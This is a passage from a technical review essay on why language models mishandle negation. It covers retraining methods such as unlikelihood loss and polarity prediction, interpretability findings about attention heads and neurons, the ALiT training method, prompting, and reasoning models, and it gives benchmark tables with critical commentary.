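The ordinary loss falls as the model gives a word more probability, but this loss rises. It is 0.11 when the model gives the forbidden word a probability of 0.1 and 2.30 when it gives 0.9.

To use this loss, they needed to know which word to forbid. They took sentences from Wikipedia and negated them with grammatical rules, which worked for 94 of the 100 sentences a native speaker checked. But a negated sentence taken at random may well be true, so they put the original sentence in front of it as a reference. Given "Humans have a rational soul" and then "Humans do not have a rational ___", the model has to avoid "soul". Without the reference sentence, the method worked poorly.

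To preserve what BERT already knew, they also trained it on pairs in which both sentences were affirmative. For these the loss was the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

L_KL = D_KL(p_before ‖ p).

This value is zero when the new training has not changed the model's probabilities. The table shows results on LAMA's fill-in-the-blank facts and their negated versions, neither of which the researchers used for training.

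| Part of LAMA | Original sentences: right answer, BERT | The same, after both losses | Negated sentences: original answer repeated, BERT | The same, after L_KL only | The same, after both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 13.5% | 14.0% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 2.1% |
| ConceptNet | 15.7% | 15.5% | 2.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| T-REx | 29.1% | 29.3% | 21.4% | 21.8% | 11.9% |
| Google-RE | 10.2% | 10.3% | 3.8% | 4.0% | 1.1% |

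BERT's error rates on negated sentences look low because it knows few of the facts. On T-REx it gave the right answer to 29.1% of the original sentences and the same answer to 21.4% of the negated ones, which suggests that it repeated about 74% of its right answers when the sentence was negated. After the new training, it repeated about 41%. Both percentages are estimates from averages. On SQuAD and ConceptNet, more than half of the improvement came from the KL loss alone, which involves no negated sentences.

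Negated LAMA, like the repeat rate, counts any changed answer as a success, even if the new answer makes no sense. For "Charles Nodier did not die in", the retrained BERT's top predictions were "vain", "error" and "doubt". Other changed answers made sense, such as "Microsoft" for "iOS is not developed by".

Judging whether one sentence implies another is a harder test. Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned both versions of BERT on three inference datasets and tested them on sentence pairs with an added "not". Negation training raised accuracy from 65.5% to 74.5% on RTE, the smallest dataset, but only from 44.2% to 46.0% on SNLI and from 60.6% to 60.9% on MNLI. They suspect that fine-tuning on the two large datasets erased what the model had learned about negation, and mixing unlikelihood training into the fine-tuning didn't help. On ordinary pairs, accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points in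 either direction. All of these tests put "not" on a verb, as the training did, so they provide no evidence about other kinds of negation.

### Rewording without the negation

Another remedy changes the input rather than fixing the model's weakness. In Rezaei and Blanco (2024), *Paraphrasing in Affirmative Terms Improves Negation Understanding*, a second language model rewrites the negated sentence without a negation. For example, "unpaid" might become "free". The system appends the new sentence to the original input, and a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on such inputs answers the question.

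The method raised accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1% on CondaQA, which tests reasoning about negated statements in a passage. Repeating the negated sentence unchanged raised it only to 65.2%, so the gain doesn't come just from pointing the model to the right place in the passage. The method isn't tied to particular negating words. On the CommonsenseQA questions where the negation matters, F1 rose from 0.67 to 0.70.

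The rewriting is unreliable, however. In a sample of 100 sentences from the better-scoring rewriter, 64 kept the original meaning and 23 still contained a negation. A model trained with the rewritten sentences also comes to depend on them. When Rezaei and Blanco left them out at test time, accuracy fell to 62.8%, below that of a model trained without them. Performance on ordinary sentences declined little, except that F1 on WSC questions without a negation fell from 0.67 to 0.62.

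Rezaei and Blanco's baseline RoBERTa model scored 64.9%, while the CondaQA paper reported 54.1% for the same model. Rezaei and Blanco attribute the difference to training for 18 passes through the data instead of 10. The 10.8-point difference is about five times the gain from the rewording.

Rewording also seems unlikely to help with exclusion questions. "What is not the capital of Spain?" has no affirmative equivalent, since "Which city is something other than the capital?" is still a negation.

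### Predicting whether the next sentence is negative

In a later paper, *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, the same two researchers went back to changing the training. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on one of two tasks, using pairs of consecutive Wikipedia sentences.

In *Next Sentence Polarity Prediction*, the model reads the first sentence and predicts whether the second contains a negation. If "The computer screen stayed blank" is followed by "It didn't display any images", the correct answer is yes. In the other task, here called the *continuation task*, the model reads both sentences and judges whether the second really follows the first. Half the time, a program has reversed the second sentence's meaning by adding or removing a negation ("It displayed some images").

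Any text with consecutive sentences can supply training data for both tasks. The program handles only "not", "n't" and "never". Rezaei and Blanco tested the retrained models on nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | BERT-large | + polarity | + continuation | RoBERTa-large | + polarity | + continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CondaQA, accuracy | 48.5 | 51.8 | 51.9 | 64.9 | 67.3 | 68.0 |
| RTE, pairs with added "not", accuracy | 53.4 | 69.1 | 78.9 | 84.7 | 81.1 | 87.2 |
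| SNLI, the same | 50.0 | 51.9 | 52.7 | 56.0 | 53.6 | 56.5 |
| MNLI, the same | 67.5 | 67.9 | 67.7 | 69.9 | 69.7 | 69.9 |
| QNLI, negated items, F1 | 87 | 90 | 90 | 92 | 93 | 93 |
| WiC, negated items, F1 | 62 | 63 | 68 | 66 | 65 | 67 |
| WSC, negated items, F1 | 58 | 63 | 63 | 71 | 75 | 75 |
| Negated LAMA, original answer repeated (lower is better) | 11.7 | 6.1 | 3.9 | 8.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Original LAMA, right answer | 17.7 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 12.5 |

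The LAMA rows show averages over LAMA's four parts. The gains for RoBERTa-large, the better model, are mostly small. Polarity prediction made it worse on WiC and on three of the negation benchmarks that are harder than LAMA to score well on with shortcuts.

The gains on CondaQA carry over to other kinds of negation, since training covered three negating words and the test covers more than 200. But the models also improved on CondaQA passages with the negation edited out. BERT-large rose from 47.8% to 52.7% with the continuation task, and RoBERTa-base, a smaller model, rose from 44.1% to 59.6%. Better handling of "not" can't directly explain those gains, though comparing sentences that differ only in whether they are negated may improve a model's reading comprehension in general.

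Training on either task alone only slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary facts. After training on both at once, RoBERTa-large completed 3.7% of the T-REx facts correctly, down from 15.5%.

### Whether training on one kind of negation helps with others

If models mishandle "not" because they have seen too few useful examples, the choice of examples should matter. Tan and Blanco compared training on single words such as "not", on phrases such as "no longer", and on words with a negative prefix or suffix, such as "unable". They built three equally large sets of Wikipedia sentence pairs, one for each kind of negation, and used each set for polarity prediction.

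RoBERTa-large scored 68.0% on CondaQA after training on negation by prefixes and suffixes, 65.4% after training on negating phrases, and 65.2% after training on single negating words. The model trained on prefixes and suffixes also did better on other kinds of negation. On passages with a single-word negation, it scored 70.7%, compared with 67.5% for the model trained on single words.

Tan and Blanco suggest that models already handle single negating words fairly well and have more to learn from prefixes, suffixes and phrases. Prefixes and suffixes also offer more variety, with 167 different negating words against 36 single words and 11 phrases. When the researchers used only six expressions of each kind, equally often, prefixes and suffixes still gave the best results on CondaQA, but their lead over single words shrank to 0.3 points for RoBERTa-large.

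This result is odd given the design of the task. A model doing polarity prediction reads only the first sentence, so its input never includes the negation it is predicting. It can learn when writers tend to use negation, but the task does not train it to interpret negation. Even the prediction is hard. A simple classifier given the first sentence was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

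The size of the gains is also doubtful. The starting score for RoBERTa-large is again 54.1%, not 64.9%. Measured from 64.9%, prefixes and suffixes add 3.1 points and single words add 0.3. As a control, Tan and Blanco trained RoBERTa-large on affirmative sentences only, using BERT's original task of judging whether one sentence follows another. It scored 63.9%, a gain of 9.8 points, compared with 13.9 for prefixes and suffixes. They describe this control as harmful, but it harmed only the other three models tested.

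The study also included small chat-type models, which are closer to those in use now. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 58.9% to 59.6% on CondaQA, which was not a statistically significant gain. All five benchmarks in the study focus on negation, so they don't show whether the training made models worse at ordinary questions.

*Monotonicity NLI* is the set of reversed inferences on which InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3. *ScoNe* (2023), a benchmark paper that reviews earlier tests, reports that BERT failed on this set after fine-tuning on general inference data but succeeded after further fine-tuning on examples of the same kind. This is good evidence that models lack the right training rather than the ability to learn, but it also shows that the learning can be narrow. In Tan and Blanco's test, RoBERTa-large gets 6% of the negated pairs right with only general inference data, and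 their best polarity training raises this to 21.5%, which is still worse than guessing.

*Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) found a similar limit. Its best model, a RoBERTa already trained on sentence pairs with an added "not", still did worse when another word, such as "nobody", expressed the negation. It had the most trouble with negated quantifiers, such as "not all".

Training on several kinds of negation seems to carry over better to other tests. Truong and colleagues fine-tuned MPNet on four kinds: "not" on a verb, words such as "no" and "nobody", prefixes and suffixes, and opposites. On NevIR, where a system has to rank two documents correctly for each of two contrasting queries and guessing gives 25%, its score rose from 8.1% to 40.6%. On queries that exclude something, it rose from 69.3% to 73.1%. An older version of MPNet, which other researchers had fine-tuned on 80,000 pairs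 from negation datasets, scored only 46.8% on those queries, so that training had made it much worse at them.

Training also made the new model worse at ordinary search. Its score on general retrieval tests fell from 43.1 to 35.8, although its average over 56 general datasets fell by less than two points. Training on more examples increased both the gain and the loss. Yoon and colleagues also report that standard fine-tuning damages general ability in recent models, and that an objective tied to the model's confidence does less harm.

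### Encoders that respond to negation in context

The strongest evidence against this view is that some encoders use "not" correctly when the sentence gives enough context. *Context Matters* (Gubelmann and Handschuh, 2022) argues that "Birds cannot fly" is a poor test because people do say it, for instance while looking at an ostrich. A model that completes "Birds cannot" with "fly" may understand the negation but have failed to guess the situation.

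In one example from their own test, a sentence introduces Jessica, an architect "who doesn't like to sail", and the next begins "However, she does like to". The model fills in the next word, and "sail" is wrong. In the matching affirmative version, Jessica tries to sail as often as possible, so "sail" is a natural answer. The best encoder, a RoBERTa-large they fine-tuned on 315,000 Wikipedia sentences, repeated the verb in about 8% of negated cases and 52% of affirmative ones. When the second sentence was about a different person, the RoBERTa models repeated the verb about 86% of the time, so they were not simply avoiding a word that had appeared after "not".

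Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2023), in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, repeated the experiment and found flaws in it. The affirmative and negated versions differed in more than the negation, and words such as "however" and "really" greatly changed the results. With "really does" in the second sentence, BERT-large repeated the forbidden verb 96.3% of the time. A model could also get credit for avoiding a verb that it wouldn't have repeated in the affirmative version either.

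They built a stricter test from pairs like "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ___", keeping only those where the model filled the blank with the verb from the first sentence. Any change after they added a word is therefore due to that word. A model that understands negation should drop the verb when only one sentence is negated, and mostly keep it when both are negated or when the added word is "very". The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model dropped the verb.

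| Change to the sentences | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence negated | 1.2 | 16.5 | 66.9 | 82.8 |
| Second sentence negated | 3.6 | 44.7 | 27.7 | 64.7 |
| Both sentences negated | 1.5 | 9.7 | 12.1 | 43.5 |
| "Very" added to the second | 25.5 | 42.9 | 23.3 | 26.0 |

BERT-base reacted more to "very" than to "not". Only RoBERTa-large came close to the right pattern, and it still gave the forbidden verb in 17% to 35% of the cases where one sentence was negated. But it learned a good deal about negation from ordinary word prediction, without special training on it, so the claim that training doesn't teach negation is too strong.

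A defender of the co-occurrence argument can reply that these sentences are too easy a test. No text links Jessica with smoking in the way that thousands of texts link robins with birds, so "not" has only a weak association to override. The results of Gubelmann and Handschuh support this. Their best model repeated a negated verb in almost 14% of cases when the verb was its top prediction for that person, and in under 3% when it was a less likely one. But the reply implies that the model has learned something about "not", and that a strong association can outweigh it. Zhou and colleagues found such a conflict inside two open models, which have components that process negation correctly even when the final answer is wrong.

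## The view that models register negation but other processing overrides it

A model can answer "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" even if some of its parts respond correctly to the "not". On this view, those parts favor a correct answer, but other parts, which follow ordinary word associations, favor "Madrid" more strongly. If so, the model can already handle negation, and changing the balance between these parts should let it answer correctly. Two papers from 2026 looked for this conflict by altering the internal processing of open models while they worked through a question.

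Both rely on a few facts about how language models work. A model keeps a vector for each token and processes text in a stack of *layers*, each of which adds something to that vector. Some of the addition comes from *attention heads*, which move information from one token's position to another's. The rest comes from *neurons*, which work on each position separately. The scores for the next token come from the vector at the final position after the last layer. Since each layer only adds to the vector, researchers can convert a single layer's addition into scores and see which words get the highest ones, a technique called the *logit lens*.

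### Preferences that shift the right way

Zhou and colleagues wrote 81 questions about everyday categories, had GPT-4 add 81 more, and put each into four templates, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. In one pair, "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" should lead to "frog", and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" should lead to "dog". They compared only the scores of these two words and counted the negated prompt as correct if "dog" scored higher than "frog", so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

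The six models are *base models*, trained only to predict text, with about 7 billion parameters each. They answered 92% to 97% of the affirmative prompts correctly but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones.

The second measure, *sensitivity*, ignores which word wins. It asks whether the negation moved the two scores in the right direction relative to each other. Writing *s* for a word's score, a pair counts as a success if

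s(dog) − s(frog) after "not" > s(dog) − s(frog) after "indeed".

As an invented example, suppose the model scores "frog" 12 and "dog" 5 after "indeed", then 9 and 8 after "not". "Frog" still scores higher, so the model gets the negated prompt wrong, but the gap has shrunk from 7 to 1, so the pair counts as sensitive. By this measure the models succeeded on 95% to 98% of the pairs.

| Model | Affirmative prompts right | Negated prompts right | Scores shifted the right way | Negated prompts right, late heads off | First layer switched off |
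|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |

The choice of "frog" and "dog" could affect the results, since many other animals would also work. When the researchers averaged the scores of several right and wrong words for each prompt, accuracy on the negated prompts rose slightly, to between 53% and 64%, and sensitivity stayed above 97%.

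High sensitivity is only weak evidence that a model processes negation correctly, because a model can be sensitive without working anything out. The crude word-counting scheme from the previous section would pass this test, even though it still completes "A robin is not a" with "bird". The affirmative prompts also contain "indeed", which may favour "frog", so "not" may account for only part of the shift. The measure does show that these models don't ignore "not" altogether. To show that they process it correctly, the researchers had to examine the models' internal processing.

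### Switching off late attention heads

If later processing overrides a correct response to "not", disabling that processing should improve the answers. An attention head divides its attention among the current and earlier positions. To switch a head off, Zhou and colleagues let it attend only to the current position and the first token, a start marker with no content. This is a fairly mild change, because the heads already gave these two positions 64% to 80% of their attention on average. They switched off every head from a starting layer to the end of the model, tried each possible starting layer, and reported the best one.

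Accuracy on the negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%, as the table shows. The gain was 20.7 percentage points for Mistral and 7.8 for Qwen2.5. Skipping the later layers, including their neurons, helped less. Accuracy on the affirmative prompts was already close to its normal level by the best starting layer, so the gain doesn't come from a general loss of knowledge about frogs.

Still, the repaired models got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, on a test where guessing gets half right. The repair eliminated a net 18% to 38% of each model's errors. These figures are probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the best layer using the same prompts on which they reported the result. Late attention heads therefore cause some of the errors in these models, but most of the errors remain without them.

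An accuracy near 50% on negated prompts could mean that a model guesses, or that it responds to the negation on some prompts and follows the word association on others. To find out which, the researchers tested copies of OLMo 2 that its developers had saved during training. Accuracy on negated prompts first dropped sharply, then rose again and levelled off. A model that only guessed would have stayed near 50%. OLMo 2 seems to have learned early to associate "amphibian" with "frog", and later training seems to have corrected this only in part. If so, ordinary word prediction produced both the response to "not" and the association that overrides it, which brings this view closer to the one that blames training.

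### How "not gas" becomes "solid"

Zhou and colleagues then compared two hypotheses about how the correct processing works, using the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Under *suppression*, the model promotes words for animals in general and then pushes down the amphibians. Under *construction*, it first represents "not an amphibian" as a concept, perhaps close to "mammal", and this representation promotes "dog" directly.

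In the early layers, attention carries information about "not" to the position of "amphibian". The researchers trained a simple classifier on the vectors at that position to tell negated prompts from affirmative ones, and by layer 4 it was almost always right. Attention heads in the middle of the network then pass the result to the final position, where the model chooses the next word. In Llama, switching off the heads around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, while switching off those around layer 17 raised it. Switching off much later heads made little difference.

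The main evidence for construction came from the logit lens. When the prompt contained "not" and "gas", the middle heads promoted "solid". They promoted "America" for things not in Asia and "inland" for places not near the ocean. To count such cases, the researchers took the ten most promoted words from each of nine layers and had another language model judge which were related to "not Y", where Y is whatever the prompt negates. In more than 80% of the prompts, at least one word was. Among the ten most demoted words per layer, at least one was related to Y itself, such as "Europeans" for "not in Europe", in just over 30% of the prompts. Both counts peaked at layer 14.

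They concluded that models use both mechanisms but mainly construction. Their comparison is biased towards construction, though, because each of the ninety promoted words is a chance of a match, and far more words are related to "not biodegradable" than to "biodegradable". The judge accepted "remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable". The peak at layer 14 is better evidence, because switching off attention heads there does the most damage.

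In the last step, neurons in roughly layers 17 to 25 turn the concept into an answer. The researchers split the neurons' output into simpler components and inspected the most influential ones by hand for about 20 prompts. They could interpret components for eight of these prompts. For "Here is a list of operating systems that are not open source", one component promoted "Windows" and ".exe".

### Inside the Madrid mistake

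The benchmark of Yoon and colleagues differs in that its questions negate a single fact, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" They examined four instruction-tuned models, Gemma 3 at 4 and 12 billion parameters, Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and worked mostly on the larger Gemma. To find out how the models succeed, they started with questions where the model had correctly changed its answer when the question was negated, for instance from "Madrid" to "Paris".

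They ran the original and the negated question, replaced one piece of the processing of the negated question with the matching piece from the original, and measured how far the answer moved back, using the gap between the log-probabilities of "Paris" and "Madrid". A value of 100% would mean that the replacement fully undid the effect of the negation. The table gives the largest effect for each route that information could take through the 48 layers of the larger Gemma.

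| Route | Layers | Share of the negation's effect undone |
|---|---|---|
| From "not" to "the capital of" | 8–11 | 15.1% |
| From "the capital of" to the final position | 22–25 | 21.9% |
| From other words to the final position | 22–25 | 21.9% |
| From "Spain" to the final position | 28–31 | 15.6% |
| From "not" directly to the final position | – | 1.3% |

The effect of "not" reaches the end of the question mostly indirectly, through the words that specify what kind of answer is needed. This part of the result agrees with Zhou and colleagues, who also found that the effect first reaches the words that "not" negates.

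At the final position, negation changed the vector in nearly the same direction whatever the question was about. At layer 22, the cosine similarity between the changes for individual questions and their average was 0.85, where 1 means the same direction. When the researchers subtracted the average change while the model was processing a negated question, the model went back to its answer to the question without the negation in up to 48.6% of cases at the best layer.

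The shared direction matters less in the other model families. Subtracting it raised the share of original answers from 13.8% to 40.1% in the smaller Gemma but only from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen. In Llama the share barely moved, from 19.6% to 19.7%, but that test used layer 24, and the effect in Llama is largest at layer 13. In a separate test on two sets of factual questions, subtracting the direction moved Llama's answers 21% of the way back at layer 14 and Qwen's 5% of the way back at layer 16.

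After this signal arrives, three things change in the larger Gemma. First, certain heads draw less on "Spain". These heads retrieve the fact that leads to "Madrid" in the original question, so that retrieval weakens. One head in layer 31 cut its attention to the words that identify the answer from 36.3% to 8.6%. Second, other heads, which support cities in general, draw more on "the capital of". Removing their output makes every city less likely, not only the one the model chose. Third, some neurons promote particular cities and tend to promote the same ones whichever country the question names, which is why the model favours a particular answer.

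Undoing the changes in the five most affected heads and 256 neurons, out of more than 350,000, reversed 35.2% of the negation's effect, compared with about 2% for the same number of randomly chosen components. The identified components clearly matter, but nearly two thirds of the effect comes from other parts of the model.

The third change also doesn't fully fit the account. When the researchers doubled the change in the 256 neurons, the probability of the original answer fell by a typical factor of almost 4,000, and that of the alternative fell by a factor of about three. So these neurons make "Paris" more likely relative to "Madrid" mainly by lowering the probability of "Madrid".

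### Why the most confident answers survive

The more confident the models had been in an answer, the more likely they were to repeat it when the question was negated. By contrast, people who are sure that Madrid is the capital of Spain should find it easy to name a city that isn't. On the classical account in psychology, which Yoon and colleagues use as a comparison, people first form the thought without the negation and then use it to decide what to exclude. Later work suggests that the two steps overlap, but on either account firmer knowledge should help.

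We would expect this if "not" produces a push of limited size. Suppose, again with invented scores, that the model gives "Madrid" 10, "Barcelona" 6 and "Paris" 5 for the original question. The negation takes 2 points from "Madrid" and adds 2 to "Paris", so "Madrid" still wins by 8 to 7. If "Madrid" had started at 8, the same push would have left it at 6, and "Paris" would have won. The push also goes towards the favourite city whatever the question, so it can't help when that city is the original answer.

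The mistakes support the idea that the push away from the original answer is present but too weak. When the larger Gemma repeated its answer, the head in layer 31 still reduced its attention to the answer words, but only from 38.1% to 17.2%, a smaller drop than in the successful cases. The researchers also artificially strengthened the changes on 606 questions where the model always repeated its answer. Removing what five retrieval heads took from the answer words left 94.9% of the answers unchanged. Doubling the changes in the neurons instead left 58.6% unchanged, and doing both left 57.6%. In the other three models, doing both left between 54% and 67% of the repeated answers unchanged.

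However, the retrieval heads did not support the original answer more in the failures than in the successes in any of the four models, and in the smaller Gemma they supported it clearly less. They should have supported it more in the failures if confident answers survive because the model retrieves them more strongly. The lead of a confident answer must therefore come at least partly from elsewhere in the model. How well that lead predicted repetition also varied from model to model.

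### Making the push larger

If the push already points the right way, a developer could train the model to make it bigger. Yoon and colleagues call their method Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, or ALiT. It takes the model's own scores for the original and the negated question and extends the change between them:

target scores = original scores + β × (negated scores − original scores).

With β = 1, the target is what the model already does. The method picks the smallest β, up to a limit of 20, at which some other word outscores the original answer by as much as the original answer had outscored its nearest rival. A more confident original answer therefore requires a larger margin. In the example above, "Madrid" led "Barcelona" by 4 points, so an alternative has to lead "Madrid" by 4. This happens at β = 2.25, when "Paris" scores 9.5, "Barcelona" 6 and "Madrid" 5.5.

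Training then moves the model's probabilities for the negated question towards this target. A second term in the loss penalises any change in its answers to the original questions:

L = D_KL(p ‖ p_target) + 4 · L_orig.

The researchers trained the larger Gemma on 14,951 pairs of factual questions from PopQA and tested it on held-out PopQA questions and the other five sources. They compared ALiT with three standard methods. Unlikelihood training here penalises the original answer, *supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to give an answer borrowed from another question of the same kind, and *direct preference optimisation* trains it to prefer the borrowed answer to the original. "Variety" is 100% minus the share of the model's most common answer to each kind of question.

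| Method | Answer changed, PopQA | Answer changed, other sources | New answer of the right type, other sources | Variety, other sources | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 58.1% | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% | 78.04% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% | 77.68% |
| Unlikelihood training | 99.95% | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% | 77.95% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8% | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% | 76.98% |
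| Direct preference optimisation | 100% | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% | 77.36% |

Every method made the model change its answer far more often, but the three standard ones caused other problems. After unlikelihood training or direct preference optimisation, nearly half of the new answers to the other sources were of the wrong type. After supervised fine-tuning, the model fell back on a few stock answers. ALiT avoided both problems. The methods differed little in their average score on four general tests (last column), with unlikelihood training closest to the original model.

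These results are the best evidence for hidden competence. ALiT only enlarges a shift that the model already makes, and never shows it a correct answer to a negated question. What the model learned from factual questions also carried over to questions about pictures and fictional people.

The size of the gain on the other sources depends on how the researchers averaged it. They pooled all the questions, and about 70% of the pairs in those five sources concern pictures. In a separate breakdown, ALiT raised the rate of changed answers from 53.2% to 67.1% when the original answer was not the model's favourite, and from 34.2% to 40.2% when it was. No average of 67.1% and 40.2% could reach the pooled rate of 85%, so the breakdown must weight the questions differently, probably by counting each source equally. If so, ALiT helps much less on some of the smaller sources. Even with ALiT, the model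 often keeps its favourite answers, though supervised fine-tuning made this worse, lowering the rate of change from 34.2% to 18.8%.

### Suppression or construction

Both papers find that information about "not" reaches the final position through the words it negates, and that the models respond to it there, but that this response often fails to change the answer. Zhou and colleagues find that the model mainly constructs a concept, which late attention heads then outweigh. Yoon and colleagues find instead that the model weakens the original answer and promotes a favoured substitute, and they attribute the failure to the weakness of this correction itself.

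Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the questions. "Not a gas" has a natural counterpart in "solid", and a model could learn it as a concept from ordinary text. "Not the capital of Spain" has no such counterpart, so the best a model can do is name some other city. The capital question also depends on one fact that the model has to retrieve and can then weaken, while "An animal that is not an amphibian" doesn't depend on any single fact.

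The measurements also differ. Zhou and colleagues counted suppression only when a layer actively demoted words related to Y. A head that draws less on "Spain" stops promoting "Madrid" without demoting it, so a list of demoted words would miss the change. They also looked for suppression only in layers 10 to 18 of 32, whereas most of the heads that Yoon and colleagues tie to the original answer are in the second half of the larger Gemma. The 30% figure therefore probably understates suppression.

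The studies also used different kinds of models, one base and the other instruction-tuned, but both included a version of Llama 3.1 8B. In the base version, the middle heads that matter for negation sit around layer 14, and in the tuned version, the negation signal has its largest effect at layer 13. Tuning does not seem to have changed where the model handles "not".

The two explanations of failure may describe the same heads. A late head that retrieves "Madrid" from "Spain" counts as a harmful shortcut if it stays active after "not", and as successful suppression if it becomes inactive. Tests give different estimates of how much these heads matter, but the estimates aren't directly comparable because one intervention was far broader. Removing the contribution of five late heads corrected about 5% of the larger Gemma's repeated answers, while switching off all late attention corrected 33%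 of the older Gemma 2's errors.

Changing what a question negates could help decide between the two accounts. The words a model promotes should change if it constructs a concept, and stay the same if it promotes a favourite. The examples of "solid" and "inland" point to the first account and the favourite cities to the second, but neither team ran its method on the other's questions.

A third study, of a much older and smaller model, adds little. Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, traced negation in GPT-2 Small to a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6. They scored each sentence pair by the log-probability of a target word after the affirmative text minus its log-probability after the negated text, and treated a negative score as a sign that the model handles negation well. That interpretation is hard to follow, because if the target is "jump" and the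 texts end in "can" and "cannot", a negative score means that "jump" was more likely after "cannot". Switching off the heads raised the score on the researchers' own sentences and slightly lowered it on an outside set of 360 pairs. The heads therefore affect how GPT-2 responds to negation, but the study doesn't show whether they help.

### Whether a better prompt is enough

If models do register negation, a user might be able to get them to act on it without changing their internals. The simplest way is to add a warning to the prompt. Barreto and Jana (2025) tried this in *This is not a Disimprovement*, using a test of about 90,000 sentences that a model has to label true or false. They added one of four short texts to the prompt. Two told the model to watch for negation, and two told it that it was an expert on the subject.

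The largest gain was 3.2 points, from 57.8% to 60.9%, for a 2-billion-parameter Granite model from IBM. Qwen2.5 14B, the most accurate of the five models in this comparison, gained 1.7 points with one text and lost 0.6 to 2.5 points with the others. Qwen1.5 1.8B got worse with all four texts.

On sentences made misleading by an unrelated word, such as "A use may be a document in certain contexts", the paper also reports that Granite improved from 7.2% to 32.4%, which is still worse than guessing. Scores on this group are a poor measure of understanding. FLAN-T5 Base, an older Google model, got 90.5% of these sentences right but only 50.8% of the whole test, as we would expect from a model that gives nearly every sentence the same label.

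Barreto and Jana argue that accuracy depends on how much attention a model gives to the negating word. Within each model family, versions that gave it more attention tended to be more accurate, but the study covered only three sizes per family, and Barreto and Jana don't claim that the pattern is statistically significant. The results from their own prompts suggest otherwise. The text that listed "not", "no" and "never" raised Qwen2.5 14B's attention to the negating word by a third, but the model's accuracy fell slightly. Granite's accuracy improved most with a text that lowered this attention. These results fit the view that the errors arise after the model has registered the "not".

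### Step-by-step reasoning and reasoning models

A model that writes out its reasoning can first state that Madrid is the capital and then exclude it. In early tests, writing out the reasoning helped GPT-3 models with negated questions. But in another early study, *Assessing Step-by-Step Reasoning against Lexical Negation*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues tested dozens of models on syllogisms, some of them about fictional things, and found that the models' step-by-step reasoning was not robust when the problem contained a negating word.

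Recent models still do badly on negated questions when they have to answer immediately. In Hasan and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly judged whether a conclusion followed from its premises in 87% to 89% of questions without negation. When the question was negated, it was right 76.2% of the time if the conclusion followed and 24.8% if it didn't. Some of these errors may come from the ambiguous wordings described earlier.

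Many of the weaker models in that study had a fixed preference for "yes" or for "no". Hasan and colleagues scored each model by its accuracy on questions whose answer is yes or on questions whose answer is no, whichever was lower. Only 9 of the 29 models beat guessing, and only 10 did when the negated questions were left out. Most of the models could not do the task even without negation, so a hidden grasp of negation doesn't explain the weaker models' failures.

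The strongest models do far better when given room to reason. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of rules such as "e is true if f is not true" and "f is true if e is not true", and asked whether a statement was true. Under these two rules, either e or f can be true, but not both, so the answer for e depends on how we read "not". It is yes if one consistent solution is enough, no if e has to be true in every solution, and undetermined if the reading allows a third value. A fourth reading treats a statement as false if the system fails to prove it, and under that reading the computation never finishes. The prompt told the model which reading to use, and logic programs had worked out the correct answers.

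| Model | True in some solution | True in every solution | Third value allowed | Failure to prove means false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 98% | 81% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 72% | 61% | 74% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62% | 67% | 36% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 72% | 64% | 31% | 43% |

Each figure comes from about 120 rule sets, all the same size, so the perfect scores don't show that the two best models could handle every set of rules. But when the researchers shuffled the order of the rules, which doesn't affect the logic, Sonnet still scored 99.7% and Sol again scored 100%. The three open models changed their answer after the shuffle in 54% to 67% of cases.

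Bao and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the open models to state the value of each item before answering. On 44 rule sets, accuracy under the three-valued reading rose from 59% to 82% for Qwen, from 49% to 62% for Llama and from 62% to 69% for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers take this as a sign that the models fail partly because they commit to an answer too soon. With so few rule sets, the gain amounts to about three more correct answers for DeepSeek and about ten for Qwen.

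When the correct result was "undetermined", DeepSeek-R1 reached it in its written reasoning about 80% of the time but gave it as the final choice only 26% of the time. In some of the other cases the model overrode its own conclusion. In others it stated the conclusion in words that the automatic marking missed, so the gap is partly a fault of the test. o4-mini made a related mistake when it correctly recognised that an item was undetermined but treated it as false in the next step.

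Claude Sonnet 5 made no mistakes on the rule sets in one study, but in another, when Yoon and colleagues negated questions it had answered correctly, it repeated its original answer about 40% of the time. The rule sets define "not" exactly and can only be solved by working through the steps, while a question about a capital can be answered immediately. The contrast suggests that the model can handle negation but doesn't use that ability on the second kind of question. A direct test would give one model the same matched pairs with reasoning switched on and then off, but none of the 2025 and 2026 studies did this.

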